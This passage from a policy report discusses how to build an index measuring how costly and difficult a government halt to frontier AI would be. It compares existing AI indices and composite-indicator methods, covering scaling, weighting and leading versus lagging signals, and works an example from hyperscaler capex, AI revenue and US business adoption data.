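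The tool's most important omission for measuring entrenchment is business adoption. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. They also rejected opinion surveys, because pollsters changed the questions and did not always repeat the surveys every year. Both decisions make sense for a tool that has to rank 36 countries, but an index of entrenchment could cover fewer countries to get better evidence about use.

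A newer edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025. It extended the data to 2024 and "streamlined" the set of indicators. According to AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, a summary for people preparing for exams, the ranking now uses 23 indicators in seven pillars, with education and diversity merged into a talent pillar. That is a weak source for the details, and Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page still described the old set of 42 indicators in June 2026. Stanford plans another update by the end of 2026.

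The change in method between editions can greatly alter a country's score and rank. The United Kingdom scored 27.2 for 2023 in the old edition and 16.6 for 2024 in the new one, a fall of almost 40% without a collapse in British AI. India ranked fourth for 2023 in the old edition, but AffairsCloud says it rose from seventh in 2023 to third in 2024. If that is correct, the revision alone moved India's 2023 rank from fourth to seventh.

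### The OECD.AI Index and the live data

The OECD built its index to answer a narrower question, how well governments are carrying out its recommendation on AI. The recommendation sets out principles for trustworthy AI, which member governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. OECD (2026) published the index and its technical paper on 19 February. It combines 28 indicators in five components, one for each of the recommendation's policies for governments:

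- investing in AI research and development
- supporting the data, computing power and other resources that AI needs
- creating rules and institutions that encourage trustworthy AI
- preparing workers for changes in the labour market
- cooperating with other countries

Each component has sub-components, each with at least one indicator. The OECD consulted an expert group that met eight times over two years and included Stanford HAI, so the two institutions' ideas about what to measure are not entirely independent.

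A high overall score has no clear meaning for entrenchment. The score rises when a government pays for research and computing centres, which may make AI harder to stop, but also when it trains inspectors and gives regulators legal powers, which may make a halt easier to carry out. The index's indicators would be more useful separately. Some of those on rules and institutions might help estimate political resistance, though a country can have excellent institutions for supervising hiring software and still have nobody who can inspect a training run.

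The index also covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China, which would have to be part of any binding global halt, as well as India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The OECD hopes to add other countries when comparable data become available.

The OECD acknowledges these limits, saying that the index is not intended as a country ranking and is not an absolute measure of how far governments have carried out the recommendation. It plans to update the index every year but warns that the indicators and data may change, so readers should interpret year-to-year changes with care. An entrenchment index depends mainly on year-to-year changes, so this warning alone would be a good reason not to use the OECD's score.

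The site's live data are more promising. This separate collection of series supplies most of the figures behind the index and covers subjects such as venture capital, AI jobs and the use of AI by businesses. Fattorini and colleagues counted 118 indicators for 60 countries in 2024, well beyond the OECD's membership. Despite the "live" label, only some of the series update continuously. Anyone building an entrenchment index would have to check the date, original supplier and terms of use of each series. For business adoption, the live data conveniently bring together official surveys from many countries, though the survey questions still differ.

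### Why AI indexes disagree

Levy Yeyati (2025) found low agreement among indices of AI readiness, so a composite score may not settle how entrenched AI is.

Fattorini and colleagues compare several AI indices that measure different things under similar names. The Government AI Readiness Index uses 39 indicators to assess whether 193 governments could use AI in public services. The AI Preparedness Index uses 29 indicators for 174 countries and focuses more on whether the wider economy could adopt AI. The Global AI Index uses 122 indicators for 83 countries and includes general measures of technology, such as total public spending on research. A country with excellent public services and few AI companies could score well on the first and badly on the last. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) catalogues how such indices choose, group and weight their indicators,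 but does not examine the scores.

Even indices with similar aims can disagree about the direction of change. In July 2026 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state research institute, published a ranking of 46 countries that it produces with Peking University. According to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, the ranking uses 41 detailed indicators and puts the United States first and China second. Stanford also ranks them first and second, but the two institutions report opposite trends.

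| Gap between the US and Chinese scores | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese institute | 22.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 29.9 | 41.7 | Not yet published |

Stanford's gap widened partly because its indicators changed. The narrowing gap in the Chinese ranking also depends on the institute's choice of indicators. China gained more than ten points on the United States in indicators such as patents per head and activity in open-source AI projects, but fell further behind in venture capital. An index that gave venture capital more weight could have shown China losing ground overall. Both institutions may have reasons to prefer one result, and each could get it through its choice of indicators without falsifying anything.

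For a government deciding whether to halt AI now or wait, disagreement about whether entrenchment is rising or falling is much worse than disagreement about how entrenched AI is. The builder of an entrenchment index should therefore publish every input in its original units next to the score. If two versions of the index give different results, readers can then see whether the difference comes from the data or from the weights.

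### Matching indicators to sources

The table below lists the best public source for each of the leading and lagging indicators discussed earlier. Company filings and national statistics fill many of the gaps that the three providers leave.

| What the index needs | Best public source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, purchase commitments, leases and cash flow | Company filings | The share that depends on frontier AI, and companies that do not publish accounts |
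| AI computing power by owner | Epoch AI | A direct count of chips |
| Data centres under construction | Epoch AI, with permits and filings | Smaller sites, and the terms on which owners can cancel |
| Computing costs for research and for inference | Epoch AI, for OpenAI and Anthropic | The same split for Google, Meta and others |
| Developers' revenue | Filings where they exist, otherwise Epoch AI | Total spending by final users |
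| Private investment | Stanford's annual report, from Quid | State funding, especially in China |
| Borrowing for AI | Filings and central banks | Full information on who would bear the losses |
| Rental prices of old chips | Company statements and Epoch AI's analysis | A regular public series |
| Business adoption | National statistics, some through OECD.AI | Depth of use, and questions that match across countries |
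| Daily use at work | Gallup | Countries other than the United States |
| Scaled use of AI agents | McKinsey, through Stanford's annual report | Results for individual countries |
| Value to consumers | Surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Other countries, and the value of new models over old ones |
| Lobbying | US disclosure reports | Informal influence, and countries without disclosure rules |
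| Government capacity to enforce a halt | Parts of the OECD.AI Index | China, and any test of enforcement |
| Time to revert and loss of skills | None | A regular measurement anywhere |
| Military and critical infrastructure use | None | Almost everything |

Most of the good sources measure money and machines, while the main gaps are in data on what would happen to people and services without AI. An index could therefore already track the cost of a frontier halt moderately well, but not the disruption from withdrawing AI. A single score that combined all the available series would in practice measure the cost of a halt.

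National statistics offices are best placed to improve this. They can require or persuade ordinary businesses to answer, including those with no interest in AI, and they have more experience than any AI organisation in keeping a question consistent over decades. The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses every two weeks. It could ask those that use AI how long their most important service would take to recover if every AI tool stopped working tomorrow, and whether they still employ people who could do the work without AI. Many managers would guess optimistically, but their answers, collected the same way every year, would still show whether dependence was growing.

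Official figures from different countries also may not be directly comparable. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees, while the Census Bureau includes smaller ones. Since large businesses are more likely to use AI, Europe could appear to have higher adoption than the United States even if European and American businesses of the same size used it equally. An index builder could correct for this by comparing only businesses in the same size bands.

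The sources are also far better for the United States than for anywhere else. The hyperscalers file their accounts there, and Gallup's survey and the research on consumer value cover only Americans. Elsewhere, estimates of computing power are reasonable but evidence of use is patchy. The most practical first version would cover only the United States, with a separate worldwide series for computing power. It would miss some of the costs of an order that binds every country, especially those in China, but filling the gaps with medians or guesses would make a worldwide score look more reliable than it was.

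## Combining signals that move at different times

A cloud company might sign a contract for a data centre in 2026, open it in 2028 and sell its full capacity in 2029. Contracts, construction and revenue would all reflect the same dependence on AI, but years apart. Anyone combining such signals has to put dollars, buildings and survey answers on a common scale and decide what date the result describes.

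The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to building indexes. It has ten steps: define the concept, choose the data, fill the gaps, check how the series relate to each other, normalise them, weight and combine them, test the result, trace the score back to its parts, compare it with other measures, and present it. The handbook is mainly for people who rank countries. It leaves out the leading indicators that economists use to forecast recessions, because these rely on different statistical methods, and it lists the treatment of time as a subject for later versions. An entrenchment index would mostly compare one country with its own past, so its builder would have to adapt several of the steps.

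### Definition, gaps and a common scale

The OECD advises index builders to start from what they want to measure, which here is the cost of a frontier halt or a withdrawal, rather than from the data they have. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. An innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products rewards a country for spending even if no products result. Capital spending on data centres is likewise an input to daily use of AI. If a builder adds the two together, a data centre counts once when it is built and again when customers use it, so even an empty one raises the score.

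Missing data cause more trouble when the gaps depend on the missing values. People with high incomes, for example, are less likely to report them. No statistical test can detect this pattern, yet most methods of filling gaps assume that it is absent. AI data probably have this problem, because the armed forces and grid operators disclose very little and may be among the organisations most dependent on AI. If so, filling their gaps with an average from other organisations would make the estimate too low. The OECD quotes two statisticians who called filling gaps "both seductive and dangerous", partly because a completed table looks like real data.

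It is safer to try several plausible values and publish the range of results. If the loss from a withdrawal would be 400 units without military use, and military use might add 5 to 60, the published range should be 405 to 460.

Normalisation is simpler, but the popular methods suit rankings better than trends. The Vibrancy Tool's method gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 100. Applied to one country over time, it would change past scores whenever a new high or low appeared. If quarterly capex rises from $100 billion to $150 billion and then $210 billion, the three quarters score 0, 45 and 100. If capex then reaches $300 billion, those scores become 0, 25 and 55. Scores that measure distance from the average also change as new data arrive. Growth rates avoid this problem but don't show size, so a tiny industry and a vast one look identical if both grow by 10%.

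The best standard method for this purpose is to divide each value by the series' value in a fixed base period. If the first quarter is set to 100, the four quarters score 100, 150, 210 and 300, and later data cannot change those scores. This still does not make different series comparable. If capex and daily use both doubled, each would go from 100 to 200, but the two increases might not add equally to how hard AI is to stop.

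### Weights as exchange rates

Most indexes take a weighted average of their normalised indicators:

score = w₁ × indicator₁ + w₂ × indicator₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1

The weights in an average determine how much a rise in one signal offsets a fall in another, though people usually read them as statements of importance. If daily use has a weight of 0.6 and capex a weight of 0.2, a one-point rise in daily use cancels a three-point fall in capex. The OECD gives the example of a technology index whose equal weights imply that 2% more electricity consumption makes up for losing 2% of patents.

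The exchange rate also depends on the base period. Suppose data-centre capex was $100 billion in that period and 8% of employees used AI daily, and the index sets both at 100. One point then equals $1 billion of capex or 0.08% of employees, which is about 128,000 people in a workforce of 160 million. With equal weights, a $1 billion cut in capex cancels out 128,000 new daily users, a rate few people would choose deliberately.

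Equal weights are the most common choice. The OECD notes that they can hide a lack of evidence for the weights, and that a topic with more indicators counts for more. An equally weighted entrenchment index with five series on spending and one on recovery times would give spending five-sixths of the weight just because companies publish more figures about it.

Expert weights at least require someone to defend a judgement. In one method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the builder averages the results. This works for up to about ten or twelve indicators, but with more, experts struggle to stay consistent. They may also give points to whatever seems most urgent instead of what matters most. Another method asks experts to compare indicators two at a time on a scale of one to nine, which makes contradictions easier to detect. But the number of comparisons grows quickly,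 from 28 for eight indicators to 105 for fifteen.

Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. The best known, principal components analysis, finds patterns in how the series move together and typically gives little weight to a series that moves on its own. That is a poor rule for this index. Contracts, capex and chip sales move together partly because they record the same purchases, while the time a hospital needs to recover without AI might change independently of all three. The OECD also advises against such methods when there are few observations compared with the number of indicators. There are only 15 quarters from the start of 2023 through the third quarter of 2026, about one for each indicator the index would need.

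The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In the technology index that the OECD uses as a test case, patents get 17% of the weight under a statistical method and 9% when experts compare indicators in pairs. South Korea ranks fifth with equal or statistical weights but second with the experts' weights, which favour technology exports and university enrolment.

An entrenchment index can avoid some of this arbitrariness because it measures a cost. Lost asset value and extra labour costs are both measured in dollars, so they can be added without weights. Where no price exists, surveys can sometimes reveal one. The OECD describes conjoint analysis, which asks people to choose between whole scenarios and uses their choices to estimate how much of one thing they would give up for another. Cash offers like those Brynjolfsson and colleagues made to AI users are a simpler way to obtain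 a price. Experts should set weights only for components that still have no price, and those weights should stay fixed from year to year so that changes in the score reflect changes in entrenchment.

### When a low score should not cancel a high one

An arithmetic average lets a high score on one indicator fully offset a low score on another. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, offsets them only partly. Suppose asset losses score 90 out of 100 and disruption scores 10. The arithmetic average is 50 and the geometric average is √(90 × 10) = 30. If each indicator scores 50, both averages are 50. Index builders often use geometric averages to keep a country's good results from masking one very bad one.

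A geometric average is the wrong way to combine the losses from withdrawing AI. If a withdrawal caused no asset losses but closed every hospital, the average would be √(0 × 100) = 0, as though AI were not entrenched at all. Losses in the same unit should be added, so that a large loss still counts in full when another is small.

When either of two obstacles could prevent a halt alone, a low score on one should not offset a high score on the other. A government might have ample money to cover the losses but no legal authority to enter a data centre. If the financial obstacle scores 10 and the legal one 95, the arithmetic average is 52.5, which makes a nearly impossible halt look moderately difficult. The geometric average is even more misleading, at about 31, and it also depends on whether the builder scores difficulty or ease. If the builder scores ease, the figures become 90 and 5, and their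 geometric average is about 21, which converts to a difficulty of 79.

Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, apply the second version to the supply of AI. They draw on O-Ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes production in which one failed part can ruin everything else. Their index combines the vulnerability, V, of five inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

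index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

The α values are weights that add up to 1. If any input is completely vulnerable, one of the brackets is zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1.

| Input | Weight | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.40 | 0.854 |
| Energy | 0.30 | 0.900 |
| Capital | 0.15 | 0.525 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.537 |
| Data | 0.05 | 0.293 |

Pirrone and colleagues report an overall score of 0.82, or 0.55 if all inputs are weighted equally and so are the measurements within each input. Applying their formula to the component scores they publish gives about 0.81 and 0.59. They set the weights by asking how much AI production would fall if each input were halved, with a language model suggesting answers under human supervision. They consider the weights preliminary and would like an expert panel to review them.

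Their index measures nearly the opposite of entrenchment. By their figures, Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. This concentration leaves AI companies vulnerable to a war or an earthquake, but governments wanting a halt would also have fewer factories to watch. The useful part for an entrenchment index is the formula, which suits obstacles such as missing legal authority, too few inspectors or too few votes in the legislature.

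The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would describe power between pairs of groups, such as technology companies and governments, rather than rely on a single number. Each pair's profile would record one group's resources, how it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can influence and how strongly, and what each side gives up as a result. The proposal is a framework and contains no scores. A set of profiles would be harder to quote than one figure, but it would suit measuring political resistance, because a company's budget does not show whether legislators listen to it.

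The Delphi method is a good way to consult experts. Participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for prominent participants to dominate. This would matter for an entrenchment index, because employees of AI companies know a lot about how customers use their products but may have reason to exaggerate the harm a halt would do.

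### How to test the score

Because many choices in building an index are debatable, the OECD recommends recalculating it with different indicators, data errors, scales, weights and averaging rules. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the score varies across these versions, and sensitivity analysis shows which choices cause most of the variation.

Pirrone and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in which they varied each measurement by up to 20% but kept the weights fixed. The score fell between 0.76 and 0.87 in 95% of them. Equal weights give a score of 0.55, far outside that range, so the choice of weights mattered much more than the measurement errors they simulated.

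A further test by Pirrone and colleagues exposes a weakness in the formula. When they dropped two measurements they had little confidence in, the vulnerability score for energy rose from 0.90 to 1.00, and so did the whole index. They take this as stronger evidence of an energy bottleneck, but it looks more like a result of how they scaled the data. Their rule gives the maximum score whenever AI's electricity use grows faster than world energy production. AI's electricity use was growing by 15% a year and world energy production by 4%, but AI growth of 5% would have scored the same. A score of 1.00 implies that the energy supply has no capacity to sustain AI production, yet six developers had released seven leading models in the previous three months.

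An entrenchment index that uses this formula for political obstacles should therefore reserve the maximum score for an obstacle that would certainly block a halt. Its builder should also vary the weights and the formula in the same simulations that vary the data. The most useful result to publish would be how much the cost of a halt grew in each version. The government can use that result if the cost rises by 40% to 60% in nearly every version, but it needs better data first if the increases range from 10% to 150%.

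### When one firm's spending is another's revenue

When a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of chips, its capex and the chip maker's revenue both rise by $10 billion. An index that gives equal weight to capex, chip makers' revenue and daily use of AI would count this purchase in two of its three parts. According to the OECD, when two indicators measure the same thing, the true weight of that thing is the sum of their weights. Robustness tests can also make the index look more reliable than it is, because if the builder drops capex, chip revenue still shows the same rise.

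Looking for closely correlated series only partly solves the problem of double counting. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the OECD found a correlation of 0.88 between the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. It left open whether these were duplicates or separate aspects of readiness. When the series measure payments, the index's builder can often settle the question by tracing who paid whom.

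Circular payments add to the overlap. Pirrone and colleagues report that Microsoft has invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic. When AI companies spend such money on their investors' cloud services, it can be counted as private investment, as cloud revenue and, once the cloud company buys more chips, as capex.

Revenue and asset values also overlap. The data centre in the earlier examples is worth $9 billion because customers are likely to pay for its services, so adding those future payments to its value would count the same loss twice. The overlap is harder to spot when the signals move at different times. If an index includes contracts, capex and revenue, one data centre can raise the score when the company signs the contract, again when it pays the builders and a third time when customers arrive. The index would then show dependence growing for years when it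 had grown only once. The index's designers can avoid this by counting each project once, at its latest stage, and moving it from the leading signals to the lagging ones when it opens.

### Separate leading and lagging indices

One way to handle signals that move at different times is to group them into separate indices by timing. The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes three such indices for the US economy. According to its *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index*, the leading index has ten components, including building permits, share prices and new orders for machinery, and turns about seven months before the economy does. The coincident index tracks current conditions using employment, income, sales and industrial production. The lagging index confirms changes that have already happened.

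In January 2024 the leading index fell by 0.4%, the coincident index rose by 0.2% and the lagging index rose by 0.4%. An average of the three would have shown almost no change. The separate figures showed that the economy was still growing although several early signals were weak. An AI version could put contracts, leases and construction in a leading index, and daily use, use of agents at scale and spending by final users in a lagging one. If the leading index rose quickly and the lagging index did not, that would suggest either that dependence would follow or that companies were building more than customers wanted.

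The leading index also shows how badly such signals can mislead. It began signaling a recession in the summer of 2022, but none followed. That December, Ozyildirim's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) said the Conference Board expected a recession to begin around the end of the year or early in 2023. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*, from January 2024, still forecast that the economy would shrink in the second and third quarters of that year. A month later the Board withdrew the recession signal, even though the index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row (Reuters, *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession*, 2024).

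The signal stopped because the Board's rule requires most components to be weakening, as well as a six-month fall in the index beyond a threshold of 4.4%. By January 2024, six of the ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months. The signal returned in 2025 and had lasted three months by June, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Conference Board Anticipates Slowdown in 2025*. The Conference Board's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index December 2025* reported that it had not recurred since August. A year later the economy was still growing, at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

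Yardeni QuickTakes' *Misleading Indicators Still Misleading*, a commentary for investors, attributes the earlier false alarm to too little weight for services, and accuses the Board of adjusting its rule of thumb instead of admitting the error. The complaint about services is plausible, since four of the ten components concern manufacturing. A leading index for AI could be misleading in a similar way if it relied on data-centre construction. If developers could serve the same customers with half as many chips, construction could slump while dependence on AI kept rising.

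Replacing weak components helps, but it makes an index's track record harder to judge. Haver Analytics notes that 40% of the series in the leading index of the 1980s and 1990s are no longer in it. A revised index can fit past recessions well because its designers already knew when those recessions happened. Economists can still compare the leading index with several recessions, but nobody has ordered a worldwide halt to frontier AI, so the designers of an entrenchment index would have no comparable events to test it against.

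### One score with lagged terms

A builder who wants a single score can delay the leading signals until they should have taken effect:

score now = a × commitments k years ago + b × use now

Here a and b are weights and k is the usual delay between a commitment and the use of what it pays for. Suppose contracts rise from 100 to 300 between 2024 and 2026, while use rises from 100 to 150. With equal weights and a two-year delay, the 2026 score is (100 + 150) / 2 = 125. Without the delay, it is (300 + 150) / 2 = 225, which mixes dependence in 2026 with dependence that may not form until 2028.

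The delayed score is easier to interpret, but it ignores the newest contracts, which are the main reason to collect leading signals. It also assumes that the delay k is stable. The delay differs greatly between chips and power contracts, and a shortage of transformers or builders could lengthen either. A separate k for each signal would help, but estimating one reliably takes more years of data than the AI boom has produced. The method is better suited to checking the past, for example by testing whether contracts signed in 2024 led to more use in 2026.

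### The expected cost of a halt at a future date

The most useful approach for a government that is thinking of waiting is to convert every signal into what a halt would cost on a particular future date. The formula below is an illustration, not a published method:

expected cost at date T = existing cost that will remain at T + sum of (commitment × chance of completion by T × halt cost per dollar completed)

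The formula treats data centres as sources of future dependence, much as climate researchers treat power stations in committed-emissions accounting. These researchers estimate how much carbon dioxide existing power stations will emit over the rest of their working lives, which shows how much future warming past construction has already made likely.

The comparison has limits. Engineers know roughly how much carbon dioxide a coal plant emits for each unit of electricity, but the dependence a data centre creates varies with what customers do with it and what alternatives they keep. Emissions also accumulate in the atmosphere, while dependence can disappear if customers leave. The formula therefore has to include a date and allow for old chips wearing out.

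Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt today would cost $100 billion, nearly all of it in the lost value of data centres already running. In two years, wear will have reduced that part of the cost to $70 billion. In the earlier example, a $10 billion data centre loses $3 billion in a halt, which is 30 cents per dollar.

| Commitment | Amount | Chance of completion within two years | Expected addition to the cost of a halt |
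|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | $200 billion | 90% | $54 billion |
| Signed contracts | $300 billion | 60% | $54 billion |
| Announced plans | $400 billion | 25% | $30 billion |

The additions come to $138 billion, so the expected cost of halting in two years is $208 billion, slightly more than double today's. At even odds that a halt will prove necessary, waiting has an expected cost of $104 billion, so halting now is slightly cheaper at $100 billion. But this result depends on an uncertain estimate, the 60% chance of completing the signed contracts. If the chance is 40%, the future cost falls to $190 billion and waiting becomes cheaper, at $95 billion.

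The projects would also tend to fail together, because many companies would cancel data centres at once if investors lost confidence in AI. An expected cost of $208 billion could mean a four-in-five chance of $240 billion and a one-in-five chance of a crash after which a halt would cost only $80 billion. The average is correct for the calculation above, but neither outcome is close to it, so the index should publish both outcomes.

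The method suits a frontier halt better than a withdrawal, because for a withdrawal the last term would have to include the disruption to everyone who came to rely on the new data centre.

The method's great advantage is that anyone can check its estimates in two years by counting how many of the data centres opened. If only half of the projects given a 90% chance were finished, the index's builder would know to lower such estimates in future. There is no comparable test for weights chosen by experts. A sensible publisher would show separate leading and lagging indices, use them to estimate the future cost of a halt, and keep the lagged score to check whether past commitments turned into use.

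### Scores that lead to action

International banking rules already attach automatic consequences to a composite score. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, scores the world's largest banks by how much damage their failure could do. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial institutions, complexity, and substitutability (how hard the bank's services would be to replace). For each indicator, the committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300.

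The committee caps the substitutability category at 500 because a few banks handle so much of the world's payments and safekeeping of securities that the category would otherwise affect their scores more than the committee intended. A bank that scores 300 in the other four categories and 1,200 for substitutability would average 480 without the cap and averages 340 with it. Banks that score at least 130 must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The requirement starts at 1% of risk-weighted assets and rises with each 100-point bucket to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. For this bank, the cap reduces the extra requirement from 2.5% to 2%.

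The Basel score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. An entrenchment index would likewise measure the damage from a halt to AI, not the chance that a government orders one. But the score's cap on substitutability would be a bad idea for AI, because the lack of alternatives is a large part of why a technology is hard to remove. The score is also unsuitable for tracking growth because it uses shares, so no bank's score would change if every bank doubled in size. A regulator could use a similar score to decide which AI companies need plans for an orderly shutdown, but not to judge whether the whole industry had become harder to halt.

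The buckets make the rule predictable, but they treat very similar banks differently. A bank that scores 329 needs extra capital of 1.5%, while one that scores 330 needs 2%. That half-point step is tolerable for capital requirements. But if crossing a similar line triggered a halt to AI training, a tiny revision to the data could determine whether an entire industry had to stop training.

The technology analyst Azeem Azhar uses a simpler method to judge whether the AI boom has become a bubble. His dashboard has five gauges: investment compared with the size of the economy, investment compared with AI revenue, the growth of that revenue, share valuations, and the quality of the funding. Each gauge can turn from green to amber to red, and the more gauges are red, the more reason there is to worry. He uses earlier booms, such as those in railways and telecommunications, to interpret the readings.

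Counting red gauges avoids having to set an exchange rate between signals, because strong revenue growth cannot turn a red funding gauge green. A count is also easy to explain, but it discards most of the information in the data. The OECD criticizes similar methods for this, since they treat both a country 25% above the average and one 30% above it as "above average". Likewise, a gauge that has barely turned red counts as much as one far past the line, and once all five are red, the total stays the same even if conditions keep getting worse.

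An entrenchment index could not adopt Azhar's gauges unchanged, because a red gauge signals fragility. Heavy investment with little revenue would turn a gauge red, but it also adds to the assets that would lose value in a halt today. An entrenchment dashboard would therefore need separate gauges for how much a halt would cost now and how likely that cost is to collapse even if no halt occurs.

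## A worked example with published figures

The index below combines three published series to show how much of an entrenchment score comes from the data and how much from its designer's choices. It is an illustration, not a published method. The capex of the largest cloud companies is a leading signal. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and the share of US businesses that use AI are lagging signals. Only the business-use series is limited to the US, since the companies build data centres and sell AI worldwide.

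### The raw figures

Fitzgerald's capex totals leave out Oracle. The other four hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2023. The $210 billion they spent in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion.

The 2025 total has to come from growth rates. Capex in the first quarter of 2026 was $133 billion, 72% more than a year earlier and 4% more than in the previous quarter, according to Fitzgerald's site, Platformonomics. The second quarter came to $172 billion, up 77% on the year, and the third quarter of 2025 to $114 billion. In billions of dollars:

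2025 capex = 133 / 1.72 + 172 / 1.77 + 114 + 133 / 1.04 ≈ 416

The latest four quarters total $643 billion, with about $128 billion from the last quarter of 2025 and $515 billion from the first nine months of 2026.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives combined revenue run rates of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion for Anthropic at the end of September 2026. OpenAI told investors that its September figure was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The two figures add up to about $121 billion.

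That sum mixes gross and net revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's earlier figure of $70 billion was an attempt to match Anthropic's gross accounting. If both companies reported gross revenue, the total would be $141 billion. Reuters also found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of sales made through them, and that those sales made up half its revenue last year. If they still do, subtracting the partners' share from Anthropic's revenue gives a net total of about $115 billion.

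The data on business use have a more serious problem, because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that under the new question, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. TechInformed, a technology news site, puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026.

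| Series | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Latest in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, previous four quarters | $155 billion | $250 billion | $416 billion | $643 billion (September) | Fitzgerald |
| Combined annualised revenue | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | $121 billion (September) | You and Bye; Ehsan and KSL for 2026 |
| Businesses using AI, old question | About 5% | About 6% | About 10% | **Break** | Rounded working values |
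| Businesses using AI, new question | **Break** | **Break** | 18% | 21% (second quarter) | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*; TechInformed |
| Businesses using AI, joined | 9% | 10.8% | 18% | 21% | Old values × 1.8 |

The old-question values are approximations, not published figures. The 10% assumes a small rise from the roughly 9% that the Federal Reserve reports for mid-2025. Poleg's *Firms using AI* explains how to extract exact values from the Census Bureau's national spreadsheet. The joined series multiplies the old values by 18/10 so that both questions give the same share at the end of 2025.

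Without this correction, business use would appear to have tripled during 2025, from 6% to 18%, whereas in the joined series it rose by two-thirds. Joining the series requires assuming that the new wording would have raised the share by the same proportion in 2023, when fewer firms had AI tools for tasks such as writing emails. Even the recent rise is uncertain, since the share fluctuated between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

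### Three ways to scale the same data

Min-max scaling here applies the Vibrancy Tool's 0-to-100 method to each series over time. Growth scaling sets the 2023 base period to 100. The GDP version divides capex and revenue by US GDP before applying growth scaling. It uses rounded GDP figures of $28, $29, $31 and $32 trillion, the last of which is an estimate for the four quarters to September 2026.

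| Scaling | Series | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Capex | 0 | 19 | 53 | 100 |
| Min-max | Revenue | 0 | 4 | 23 | 100 |
| Min-max | Business use | 0 | 15 | 75 | 100 |
| Growth | Capex | 100 | 161 | 268 | 415 |
| Growth | Revenue | 100 | 310 | 1,429 | 5,762 |
| Growth | Business use | 100 | 120 | 200 | 233 |
| Growth relative to GDP | Capex | 100 | 156 | 242 | 363 |
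| Growth relative to GDP | Revenue | 100 | 299 | 1,290 | 5,042 |

With min-max scaling, all three series reach 100 in the latest period, so their average does too. The method gives 100 to the newest value of any series that keeps rising, so an index of 100 doesn't mean that AI has little room to become more entrenched. Business use scores 100 although 79% of businesses don't use AI, and it would have scored the same if it had risen only from 20% to 21% over the whole period.

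Another year of growth would lower the 2026 average. Suppose that in 2027 capex reaches the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely, combined revenue reaches $300 billion and 25% of businesses use AI. The 2026 average would then fall from 100 to 58, even though the 2026 data would be the same.

Growth scaling has no upper limit, but it lets revenue dominate the index. Revenue has risen almost 58-fold from a tiny base, while capex has roughly quadrupled and business use has a little more than doubled. Revenue therefore accounts for 90% of the latest score in an equally weighted arithmetic average.

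The score is more sensitive to an error in base revenue than to a much larger error in current revenue. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama* that OpenAI's annualised revenue had recently passed $1.6 billion in late 2023, and Futurum Group puts Anthropic's at $87 million in January 2024. Together, these figures give a base of about $1.7 billion rather than $2.1 billion. Using the lower base raises the equally weighted arithmetic score by 22%, from 2,137 to about 2,600, while adding the disputed $20 billion to OpenAI's current revenue raises it by only 15%.

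Dividing by GDP makes little difference, because the economy grew by only about 14% over the period on these rounded figures. Capex rose from about 0.55% to 2.0% of US GDP, and revenue from 0.0075% to 0.38%. These percentages show the scale of the spending better than an index number does, though they compare worldwide spending and sales with US GDP alone. With min-max scaling, both series would still reach 100 in the latest period.

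### Different weights and averages

The next table compares equal weights with weights that favour present use: 0.2 for capex, 0.2 for revenue and 0.6 for business use. With growth scaling, the geometric version of the second set is:

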